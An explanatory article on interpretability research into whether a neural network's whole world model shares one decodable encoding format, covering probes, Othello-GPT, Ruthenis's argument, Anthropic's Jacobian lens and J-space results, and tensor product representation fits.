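# Decoding a neural network's world model as a whole

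## What it would mean to decode a whole world model

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers. People write the training procedure that adjusts these numbers, but they don't choose the numbers themselves and can't tell what information the numbers hold just by looking at them. Many researchers think that a network trained to predict text, images or game moves develops a *world model*, an internal part that represents the state and workings of whatever its data describe. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out alternatives on it before acting.

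Whole-model decoding is the attempt to make a network's entire world model readable at once. It assumes that the network stores its information about the world under a consistent *encoding scheme*, a rule for turning contents into numbers, so that anyone who worked out the rule could read everything stored under it. Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), proposed the approach in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). Researchers usually practice feature-by-feature interpretation instead, in which they find one property that a network represents, label it, and move on to the next.

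### Weights, activations and the residual stream

The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that a network learns during training, and they stay the same whatever a user types. The *activations* are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, describes a language model with 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers. As the model processes a text, it keeps a running list of 2,880 activations for each token (a word or piece of a word).

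That running list is the *residual stream*. Most current language models, gpt-oss among them, are *transformers*, and the layers of a transformer work by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule, which in simplified form is:

hₙ = h₀ + (A₁ + M₁) + (A₂ + M₂) + … + (Aₙ + Mₙ)

Here h₀ is the list of numbers a token starts with, and hₙ is the list after layer n. Each A is the contribution of an attention module, which mostly carries information from one token's position to another. Each M is the contribution of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which mostly transforms the information already at a position and retrieves facts. For example, if a toy stream of three numbers starts at (1, 0, 2), attention adds (0, 3, 0) and the MLP adds (−1, 0, 1), then the next layer receives (0, 3, 3). In gpt-oss-120b there are 72 such additions, two per layer.

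*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the residual stream to a shared memory because layers add to it without overwriting it. This makes the stream an obvious place to look for a common format, though two distant layers could still use its 2,880 numbers in different ways.

### Features, probes and interventions

A *feature* is a property that a network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Suppose a network has only two activations and "French" lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each activation by the matching number in the direction and adding the results measures how French the input is. The activations (3, 4) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while (4, −3) give 0. Under the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, every activation vector is approximately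 a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, where the features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. In the triangle, three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is on at strength 1, its own direction reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative readings picks out the right one. With two features on, each of them reads 0.5 and the absent one reads −1, so the rule still picks the right features, but at half their strength. With all three on, the directions cancel and every reading is 0, the same as when no feature is on. Superposition is therefore useful only if the features seldom occur together.

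A decoder therefore cannot assume one feature per neuron, and a linear decoder may not be enough. Ignoring negative readings is already a nonlinear step, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) formally distinguishes superposed features that a linear decoder can recover from those that need a nonlinear one. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, are the best-known tool for finding superposed features. Barez and colleagues stress that neither hypothesis has a rigorous proof. They treat linear representation as a useful approximation that fails in some settings, and note that neurons can respond to several unrelated things for reasons other than superposition.

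A *probe* is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. The standard example comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue transcripts of Othello games with legal moves. Players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. The network received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. Nonlinear probes could still read the current position from its activations, but linear probes did badly.

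In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square by whether it held a disc of the player to move, a disc of the opponent, or nothing. Replacing the labels black, white and empty with these raised accuracy in the later layers from about 75 percent to over 99 percent. The old labels did worse because a network that marks discs as "mine" and "yours" uses the same direction for black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction represents black throughout the game.

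A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may never use it. To find out whether it does, researchers make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to activations or weights, and check whether behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for a square to the residual stream to flip the disc there on the network's internal board, then compared the predicted moves with those legal on the altered board. Errors averaged 2.72 per position without the change and 0.10 with it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since tested the basic idea of an internal board on larger models, covering seven model families, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports what it presents as more direct evidence for such a board.

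### A definition of "world model"

The term "world model" has no settled meaning, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) and *Beyond World Models* (2025) both observe. *Beyond World Models* adds that having a world model would not amount to understanding. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria that an experimenter can test.

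Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. A camera, α, turns the room into input, the first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the rest of the network turns those into commands for the motors. Now let M be a simplified description of the room: the robot's place on a floor plan. The activations contain M as a world model if some simple function g reads it off correctly:

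φ(W) = g(f₁(α(W)))

where φ is the rule for placing the robot on the plan by looking at the room itself. The word "simple" does a lot of work here. Allow g to be arbitrarily complicated and almost anything counts, because g could do all the modelling that the experimenter wanted to credit to the network. In practice g is usually a linear probe or the value of a single neuron, and φ is something a person can state.

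Further conditions rule out trivial cases. Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. Even plain counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model does not prove that the model built it. They call a world model *emergent* if no equally simple function reads M from the output, since a network whose task is to label sentiment will necessarily represent sentiment.

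It is *causal* if M predicts some aspect of the network's later output. For example, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote hostile reviews when that neuron was held at zero and friendly ones when it was held at one.

The definition leaves out a lot, mostly on purpose. It covers states but not the effects of actions, whereas in reinforcement learning a world model predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions, as *World Models* (2026) explains. Good performance alone doesn't satisfy the definition, because a lookup table could track a game of tic-tac-toe perfectly without modelling anything. A network may satisfy the criteria approximately while relying on rules of thumb for much of its output, and Li and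 colleagues say that Othello-GPT does this. They also speculate that in general-purpose systems the most anyone can hope to find is *local* world models, each of which holds for a limited range of inputs.

For whole-model decoding, the definition's most important omission is that it does not require different parts of a world model to share a format. The sentiment neuron and the Othello board each meet the definition separately. A network could meet it in a thousand cases with a thousand unrelated codes, and then understanding one code would not help with decoding the next. Reading the whole model from one encoding scheme requires the stronger condition that the reading functions g all follow from a common rule.

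### Layout, vocabulary and contents

Suppose a weather service keeps its readings as four-digit records. The first two digits identify the station, and the last two are the temperature in degrees Celsius plus 40, which avoids minus signs. The record 1752 means that station 17 measured 12 degrees. A stranger finds the archive without the manual that explains this format.

The stranger might get the *layout* from the records alone. The last two digits drift up and down through the year, and the first two recur like names, so the boundary probably falls in the middle. From then on the stranger can split every record in the archive, and every record the service will ever add. But station 17 could still be an airport or a mountain top. To know which, the stranger needs the *vocabulary*, which ties each symbol to something in the world. The *contents* are what the records state once both are in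 place: 12 degrees at this airport. (The offset of 40 could go under either heading. It belongs to the rule for writing numbers, yet it takes a thermometer to discover it.)

The stranger can learn the layout all at once but may have to learn the vocabulary one entry at a time. Matching station 17 to an airport by comparing its readings with old newspapers makes every record beginning with 17 readable, but it doesn't help with station 18, and there can be a hundred stations. The work goes much faster if the numbering follows a pattern, say from north to south, because a few known stations then roughly locate the others. So a claim to have found a network's encoding scheme could describe a modest advance (we can now split the records) or an enormous one, depending on how much structure the vocabulary has.

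Othello-GPT illustrates the difference in a real network. A linear probe misclassified a quarter of the squares when the experimenters labeled them "black" and "white", but classified nearly all of them correctly when the labels were "mine" and "yours". The network's activations were the same in both cases. The experimenters knew the game and could list its 64 squares in advance, but nobody has such a list for a large language model. Some entries on such a list may have no name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and they allow for concepts that have no natural human description.

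### Active state and stored knowledge

A probe on activations reads the network's state on one input. A perfect probe of Othello-GPT at move 20 returns the board at that move, but not the rule that enclosed discs flip, which is stored in the weights. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. The knowledge of how to do either step is in the weights. Likewise, a language model working through a cake recipe may have plenty of information about Paris in its weights and none in its activations.

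A network can use only a small share of its weights on a given input. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 alternative MLPs, called "experts", and uses four of them for each token, so only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights, about 4 percent, take part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) suggests that networks without experts also leave many weights unused on a given input. For example, a weight has no effect if it reads from a direction in which the current activations are zero.

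Decoding the whole world model also means decoding knowledge that is inactive on a given input. One way is to run the network on enough inputs to activate all of its knowledge at some point, but someone has to think of the right inputs. Reading the weights directly would avoid that problem, but Bushnaq and colleagues say that the field has made little progress in understanding how parameters compute. Their own method splits weight matrices into simple pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input. They understood the pieces well enough to rewrite by hand how one model predicts emotions. That model has 67 million weights, about 1/1,700 as many as gpt-oss-120b.

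A method that decodes activations may not decode weights, either. As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out, finding a feature does not show which weights create or use it. Activations and weights might even encode information differently, though Ruthenis considers this unlikely in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*.

The question is whether all of a large network's information about the world, both active and stored, follows one code that people could work out once and then use to read the whole network. Ruthenis expects sufficiently capable systems to have such a code. Other researchers would rather catalogue the parts, whatever the overall format, or train a second model to translate activations into ordinary language without deciphering the code. Sceptics deny that there is a single model to decode. According to Quanta Magazine, today's language models appear to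 learn "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that do not form a consistent whole.

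## The argument that a world model must keep one shared format

Ruthenis's argument for whole-model decoding starts with a comparison to computer programs. Suppose an engineer has to work out what each of several unknown programs does from its source code. If the programs are in a familiar language such as Python, the engineer can read them, run parts of them and take notes, which may take a while but is straightforward.

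Now suppose someone produced the programs by changing machine code at random until it did something useful. A patient engineer could still work out the structure of each program. But the next program would have a completely different structure, so the engineer would have to start again almost from nothing. Ruthenis thinks interpreting neural networks is generally like this.

The job is easier if the programs share a language, even one that nobody knows. The engineer can ignore what the programs do and reconstruct the language first. That could take as long as working out one of the random programs, but the engineer only has to do it once. Afterwards, every program is about as readable as Python. Ruthenis proposes that some parts of a neural network resemble programs in an unknown language, and that the world model is the most promising of these parts.

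### How exchanging messages creates a format

To explain why a network would contain anything like a language, Ruthenis imagines a Customer who can supply resources and an Artist who can make sculptures. To order a sculpture, the Customer has to tell the Artist which of the possible sculptures to make, and the Artist has to reply with the resources needed. If there are only a few possible sculptures, they can agree on a numbered list. Each number then has to mean the same sculpture every time, or the Artist will make the wrong one.

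A list stops being practical when there are many sculptures. If each sculpture shows three people, each with one of ten expressions and one of ten heights, there are 100 possible people and a million possible sculptures. But the Customer can describe any of them with ten codes for expressions, ten codes for heights and a fixed sequence for the people. The structure of the messages then matches the structure of the sculptures, and each code has to keep its meaning from one order to the next. An eavesdropper who learned the rules could read every order, including those for sculptures nobody had made before.

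Ruthenis argues that the same thing happens when training produces two specialised parts of a network that have to work together. He expects the world model to have an especially consistent format because so much of a capable AI system would depend on it. In his picture, the rest of the system includes a planner, which searches for ways to reach goals, and many heuristics, learned rules that favour some action in a particular kind of situation. If all of these need access to any concept in the world model, the concepts need a format that is the same throughout and stable over time. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* says that a researcher who worked out that format could interpret everything "in one fell swoop".

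He extends this to knowledge a system acquires while it's running. An advanced system would have to add, remove and merge concepts in its world model, and researchers might be able to find these editing operations and use them. The new knowledge would also have to work with the same planner and heuristics as the knowledge from training, so he doubts that the two kinds would be encoded differently.

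Ruthenis doesn't expect the insides of heuristics to have a common format. A heuristic needs inputs and outputs that the rest of the system can use, but no other part has to read its intermediate steps, so those can be as messy as random machine code. He is less sure about plans. The planner has to read plans it made earlier, which favours a stable format, but he thinks this format could be much harder to decode than the world model's.

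### Why there might be only one world model

A common format would be much less useful if the network had hundreds of small world models and each format covered only one of them. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* gives several reasons to expect a single world model. The further ahead a system plans, the more distant the things that affect its plans, so it has to relate facts that a system planning for the next second could ignore. Facts from different subjects also bear on each other. In Ruthenis's example, an AI that plays chess and argues with people can have a separate model for each activity if the two never affect each other. But if somebody argues with it during a game, the argument may explain a careless move, and losing the game may change how the person argues.

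The AI could also start an argument on purpose to win the game. To plan this, it would need a central planner with access to its knowledge of both chess and people. Nobody can tell in advance which facts a plan will require, so Ruthenis concludes that the planner needs access to all of them.

His last reason comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's account of consciousness. As Ruthenis summarises it, the brain pools and cross-checks information about the world in distinct events, which is when people seem to be conscious. Between these events, the information stays in separate compartments, and the brain acts on it using fairly primitive heuristics.

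These are good reasons to expect information to travel widely within a capable system, but weaker reasons to expect the system to store all of it in the same format. Two banks can keep their accounts in incompatible software and still send each other payments in a standard format. Someone who had learned that format could read every payment but none of the accounts. Likewise, the chess model could pass on a single number for how distracted the opponent seems and keep everything else in a private code. Dehaene's theory is quite similar to the bank example, since the information stays in compartments until the brain pools it.

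Ruthenis called the overall evidence mixed. He thought the theoretical case for a single world model was strong, but the models of the time didn't appear to have one, since edits to single facts in language models had failed to spread to related facts. He thought it likely both that existing models had more of a unified world model than anyone had seen and that a unified model becomes useful only at some higher level of capability, perhaps once a general planner appears. This makes his prediction hard to refute, because if researchers don't find a common format in a network, the network may just not be capable enough.

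### Stored concepts and simulations

Ruthenis also splits the world model into a store of concepts and a simulation engine. The store holds knowledge that a system can state and reason about, such as what counts as a tree. The engine uses that knowledge to run scenarios, as people do when they imagine walking through a dark forest. His arguments for a common format apply mainly to the store. Researchers could at least see which concepts are active during a simulation, but heuristics would also influence the simulation. For example, the imagined walk might bring up a fear of predators that the person didn't know they had. Ruthenis expects the heuristics behind such reactions to have no common format. He describes this part of his account as mostly informal speculation.

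The split limits what a decoding could reveal. Ruthenis expects world models to be lazy in the programmer's sense, meaning they keep a compressed description and calculate details only when needed. Someone who knows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off, has to work out what a given starting pattern leads to. A researcher could therefore read every concept in the store and still have to run the simulation to learn what the system would conclude about a particular case.

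### What success would offer for alignment

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that full access to the world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if developers couldn't read the AI's plans and goals. Human values concern abstract things, but it's much easier to train an AI to pursue something simple that people can measure. If developers could read the AI's world model, they could find its concept for the abstract thing and use that concept as the target.

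Ruthenis suggests that developers could fine-tune the AI to pursue the concept. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new system to act on it or write the planner by hand. Starting again would avoid any bad goals that the original AI had already picked up. He considers corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction from people) and following the intent behind an instruction more plausible targets than human values in full.

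One commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts can have very different purposes. Ruthenis agreed that having a concept doesn't mean caring about it, and said he planned to use the concepts to build a different agent that does care. Another commenter pointed out that a world model could contain several concepts that roughly match a human one, and that training affects which ones it contains. Developers could then read all the candidates and still not know which to choose. Ruthenis thought this might be a problem for human values but not for his other targets, because he expects different minds to converge on much the same concepts.

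### Private codes and missing modules

The Customer and the Artist need a stable code, but nobody else has to use it. If the Customer also orders from a Baker, those two can settle on a different one, and nothing in the story makes the codes match. Ruthenis accepted this for heuristics when he first set out the interface argument, expecting each one to learn its own way of reading the world model. In that case, nearly all the pressure towards a common format has to come from the planner. If a network has no general planner, or has one that uses only part of the world model, the argument for a single format is much weaker.

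A reader replied to the interface argument with a reason why formats might converge anyway. If two parts of a network already exchange information, a third part that needs to communicate with one of them would probably adapt to the existing format more easily than both could develop a new one. This seems right for parts that develop late in training, when a format already exists. It's less clear for parts that develop together, since gradient descent (the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors) changes them all at once. Even if a common format is easier to learn, that doesn't make it necessary, because two parts might still do better with a code that suits their own data.

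A network may not have separate parts. Gradient descent reduces errors in the output, and a network without separate parts can have errors as low as one with them. The interface argument can still hold to some extent, because all the layers of a transformer share the residual stream. Later layers must be able to use what earlier layers wrote, even if the network has no clear modules.

The format could still change with depth. Layer 20 might rewrite layer 10's output in a different format, and layer 30 might change the format again. A decoder could still work if a simple rule connected these formats. If they were unrelated, the decoder would have to start again at every layer, like the engineer with the random programs.

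### A shared format inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published more direct evidence in Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which it summarised in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The researchers mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory, the theory of consciousness that Dehaene helped to develop. Their motivation, which resembles Ruthenis's argument, was that a common format lets a network write an intermediate result once and have many of its processes read it.

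Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, finds the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on. Suppose that a tiny increase in one activation raises the score of "spider" by three times as much in one text and by the same amount in another. The average rate is 2. The lens measures such rates for the whole residual stream at layer n and averages them over 1,000 texts:

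Jₙ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₙ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here hₙ(t) is the residual stream after layer n at token position t, and h_final(t′) is the stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. Jₙ is a table of rates of change, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two streams. Multiplying an activation vector by Jₙ roughly translates it into the format of the final layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

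An older tool called the logit lens skips the translation, which amounts to assuming that all layers use the same format. It works well near the end of the model but gives mostly unreadable results in earlier layers, including some where the Jacobian lens finds sensible words. So the format changes with depth, but one table per layer corrects for much of the change. The tables also need little data. Even when they were built from only ten texts, the Jacobian lens was better than the logit lens at finding intermediate steps.

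This is whole-model decoding on a small scale. The researchers calculate one table for each layer and get a direction for every token in the vocabulary, without labelling any examples.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the spider component of the activations with an ant component, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swaps produced the intended answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept had its effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model works out the animal first,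 and that the swaps don't work just because the spider direction already contains some of the "8" direction.

The most important experiment for Ruthenis's argument tested whether different operations can use the same direction. The researchers used the same swap to replace France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. They repeated this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between numbers in none. These results are strong evidence of a common format for countries, but they provide no such evidence for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers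 elsewhere, or may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't capture.

The model's weights also act differently on these directions than on others. In the middle layers, an MLP amplifies them up to about ten times as much as it does random directions. A small group of attention heads specialises in copying them from one token's position to another. When the researchers disabled this group (1 percent of the heads in the relevant layers), the model's success rate at reporting an artificially inserted concept fell from 54 to 9 percent. Disabling the same number of random heads did not cause such a drop.

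There is some evidence that the format is also shared across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Sonnet 4.5 answers 大 ("big"), and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long"). This is a single example, but it agrees with earlier work. In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed the *semantic hub hypothesis*, that language models bring different languages and kinds of data into a shared space of representations. Wendler and colleagues had also decoded English-like intermediate steps from models processing other languages.

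A shared format for several languages might not extend to images or sounds. Gurnee and colleagues suspect the format they found is verbal because a language model can act only by producing words. They predict models that also generate images could develop a visual component.

### What the workspace leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues use the name *J-space* for the activations that can be built from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space is a small part of what the model computes. It accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations, and it has readable content only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers. Even at the layer with the most overlap, only about 15 percent of the features from a sparse autoencoder, excluding those that simply trigger the next word, belong to it.

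Such figures could exaggerate how much is missing, because variance is a poor measure of importance. When the researchers had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, the J-space part of a concept held only 6 to 7 percent of that concept's variance. Swapping this part for another item's put that item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 percent. Many features outside the J-space also track bookkeeping details, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

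But the J-space isn't the only place where the model represents facts about the world. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model must represent the language in at least two ways, and the swap changed only one of them. Without the swap, somebody reading the J-space would see "Spanish" in every case but wouldn't find the representation that the model uses to keep writing in Spanish.

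The number of characters in a line gives a similar result. The model tracks this number to decide where to break lines, but the number doesn't appear in the J-space while it does so. The number does appear when someone asks how long a line is, and changing it there changes the answer (in one case from 46 to 65) but not where the model breaks lines. Gurnee and colleagues also cite a finding by Bogdan and Lindsey that a model can hold a person's name or traits in one format while the text is about that person and in another format afterwards. The model can answer explicit questions only from the first format.

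These are the private formats that the interface argument doesn't rule out. They also fit Dehaene's theory, in which specialised processors work separately and share only a small selection of their results. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the J-space result a landmark in consciousness research. But they note that their theory gives the brain's workspace its own specialised neurons, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model's processing. The model therefore performs some functions of a shared workspace without a separate module for it. Gurnee and colleagues didn't find clearly separate modules outside the J-space either.

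Anthropic was studying its own models, so independent checks are valuable. The commentary includes an outside check by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available weights.

Like a probe on activations, the lens reads only the model's active state. Some stored knowledge doesn't seem to pass through the J-space even when the model uses it. Removing the strongest J-space directions over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero on two-step questions and lowered it on open-ended trivia, but hardly affected it on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Even a perfect reading of the J-space would therefore miss much of the world model, though it would include many of the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

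Even that part would be incomplete, because the lens returns a list of words without showing how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs or that eight spiders have legs. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may well assign roles to its concepts or combine them under some kind of grammar, but the lens can't detect this. Their result is like recovering much of the weather archive's vocabulary without its layout.

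## Writing a network's encoding as a single equation

The Jacobian lens returns a list of words, but a network also has to record how the words fit together. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) propose one formula for how networks do this. Their method, DISCOVER, fits the formula to a network's activations and then replaces those activations with the formula's output. If the network behaves as before, the formula has captured what the network was using.

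### The binding problem

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors for its words. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). But the sum doesn't depend on word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three words, so they have the same sum, and no decoder could recover which animal is chasing the other. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4.

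Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*, the problem of how a network ties a piece of information to its place in a structure. One solution is to have a separate vector for every combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". But 300 words in five positions would need 1,500 vectors, and a decoder would have to learn each one separately, because learning what "cats as subject" looks like wouldn't help it recognise "cats as object".

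### Multiplying fillers by roles

Paul Smolensky, one of McCoy's co-authors, worked out another solution in the late 1980s, the *tensor product representation*. It divides a structure into *fillers*, which are its elements, and *roles*, which are the positions they occupy. In "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind a filler to its role, multiply each number in f by each number in r and arrange the products in a table, written f ⊗ r. Then add up the tables for all the pairs:

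E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Here E is the vector of activations, W is a set of multipliers that turns the table into a vector the same size as E, and b is a list of numbers. W and b stay the same whatever the structure contains.

For example, pairs of letters can be encoded with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the role "first" as (1, 0) and the role "second" as (0, 1). In the pair CA, C in first place gives 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and A in second place gives 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 1). Their sum, (3, 1), encodes the pair. The pair AC gives (1, 3), so the encoding now preserves the order of the letters.

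A real network's numbers need not be as easy to read as (3, 1). For example, W might turn (x, y) into (2x + y, x + y), with b equal to zero. The network then stores CA as (7, 4), where each number depends on both letters. We can undo W by subtracting the second number from the first, 7 − 4 = 3, and the first from twice the second, 8 − 7 = 1, which gives C and A again. The same two calculations turn AC, stored as (5, 4), back into (1, 3), and they also work for the other seven pairs.

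Someone who knew the letters' numbers could work out W from just CA and AC, then read every other pair without having seen it. The goal of whole-model decoding is to do the same for a network's entire world model.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give the general rule for reading a role once W and b are out of the way. For role j, find a vector uⱼ that gives 1 when multiplied with that role's vector and 0 when multiplied with any other role's. Then

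(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) uⱼ = f₁(r₁ · uⱼ) + … + fₙ(rₙ · uⱼ) = fⱼ

Every term vanishes except the filler in role j. Such vectors always exist if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

Reading a role this way is a linear operation, like a linear probe, so if networks do use this formula, that would explain why linear probes work so often. Zhang and McCoy built probes directly from fitted formulas, and these performed about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

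The formula also predicts analogies. The lists 3, 1, 0 and 3, 5, 0 differ only in the second place, so subtracting the first list's code from the second list's code leaves just the change from 1 to 5 in that place. Adding that difference to the code for 2, 1, 7 should give the code for 2, 5, 7. In small networks trained on six-item lists, the correct list's code was the closest match to the result 99.2 percent of the time.

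The formula needs far fewer vectors than a list of combinations does. For 300 words in five positions, it needs 300 filler vectors and five role vectors, plus W and b.

Othello-GPT's encoding of the board also seems to have a shorter description. A linear probe of the board needs a direction for each of three states on each of 64 squares, or 192 in all. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that builds these directions from a vector for each square, a vector for each colour and one matrix that binds them. They then recovered the linear probes from the new probe's parameters. The directions that earlier researchers had treated as separate therefore follow a pattern.

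### Replacing the encoder of a small network

McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks learn such codes without anyone building them in. They started with a network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone. The researchers trained ten copies of the network, and all ten reversed every test list correctly.

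They then fitted the formula to the encoder's vectors by adjusting the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output was as close as possible to the encoder's. The fitting did not use the decoder. Afterwards, they fed the formula's output to the decoder and measured how often it still wrote the whole list correctly, which they call *approximation accuracy*.

The experimenter has to decide what the roles are. McCoy and colleagues tried five schemes:

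- the position counted from the left
- the position counted from the right
- both positions together ("bidirectional" roles)
- the letters on either side
- the same role for every letter, which records the letters but not their order

Bidirectional roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98 percent in all ten copies. Roles that count from the right did nearly as well. Roles that count from the left did badly, which makes sense because the network has to start from the end of the list. Giving every letter the same role also failed.

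They repeated this with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. With ten copies of each network and five role schemes, there were 600 fits. Bidirectional roles averaged above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task. The lowest average was 0.973, for a Transformer that had to compress the whole list into one vector before reversing it.

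Having more adjustable numbers didn't guarantee a better fit. The neighbour scheme had 729 roles and did worse in every case than the bidirectional scheme, which had 21. The best scheme also depended on the task. When the networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, which makes the original order irrelevant, giving every letter the same role worked reasonably well. So the general form of the code was the same throughout, but one network might not use the same roles as another.

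### Sentences packed into a full stop

Language models are harder to test because they have a vector for every token at every layer. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop, since in most language models it is the first token that can carry information about the whole sentence. They studied five layers in each of seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, all small enough to run on one graphics processor.

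They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from the full stop's activations. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it made no mistakes at any layer they tried. For lists of three to five nouns it was usually right more than 85 percent of the time, and for more complex sentences more than 50 percent, counting only word-for-word matches.

Replacing the activations with the formula's output kept the results perfect for simple sentences and hardly changed them for lists. It improved the results for complex sentences, often by a lot. In the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, the reconstruction was right 71 percent of the time from the real activations and 96 percent from the formula's output.

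McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that language models follow the formula imperfectly, and that the fitted version is a cleaned-up copy of a noisy code. This seems plausible, but it is less helpful for decoding than it sounds, because the formula needs the sentence's words and their positions as input, and those are what a decoder is trying to find. Someone decoding unknown activations has only the noisy version, from which the reconstruction got 71 percent.

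The formula also leaves some of the activations unexplained. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to sentences with a fixed subject, verb and object. It accounted for over 90 percent of the variance in three models designed to produce sentence vectors, but only somewhat more than 60 percent of the variance in three language models' activations at the full stop. The unexplained variance may be unimportant, since the J-space results showed that variance is a poor guide to what matters, or it may hold information in some other format.

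### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar

The full-stop experiments show that a newly trained network can use this structure, but not that the language model does. So McCoy and colleagues then replaced activations inside gpt-oss-20b and let the model itself produce the answer. They used one task each for arithmetic, logic and computer code, and three for language. For example, the model had to calculate 7 + −6 × 3, predict what a short Python program returns, or turn an active sentence into a passive one.

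Here the formula replaced the activations for every token of the question at all 25 layers, by the paper's count. The activations for the fixed instructions and worked examples stayed as they were. The best role scheme was specific to each task and treated each token's vector as a store of that token and all earlier ones, with a role for every pair of positions. For example, the vector for "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun".

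With these roles, the model did almost as well as with its own activations. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each vector held only its own token did worse, so the model seems to pack several pairs into one vector.

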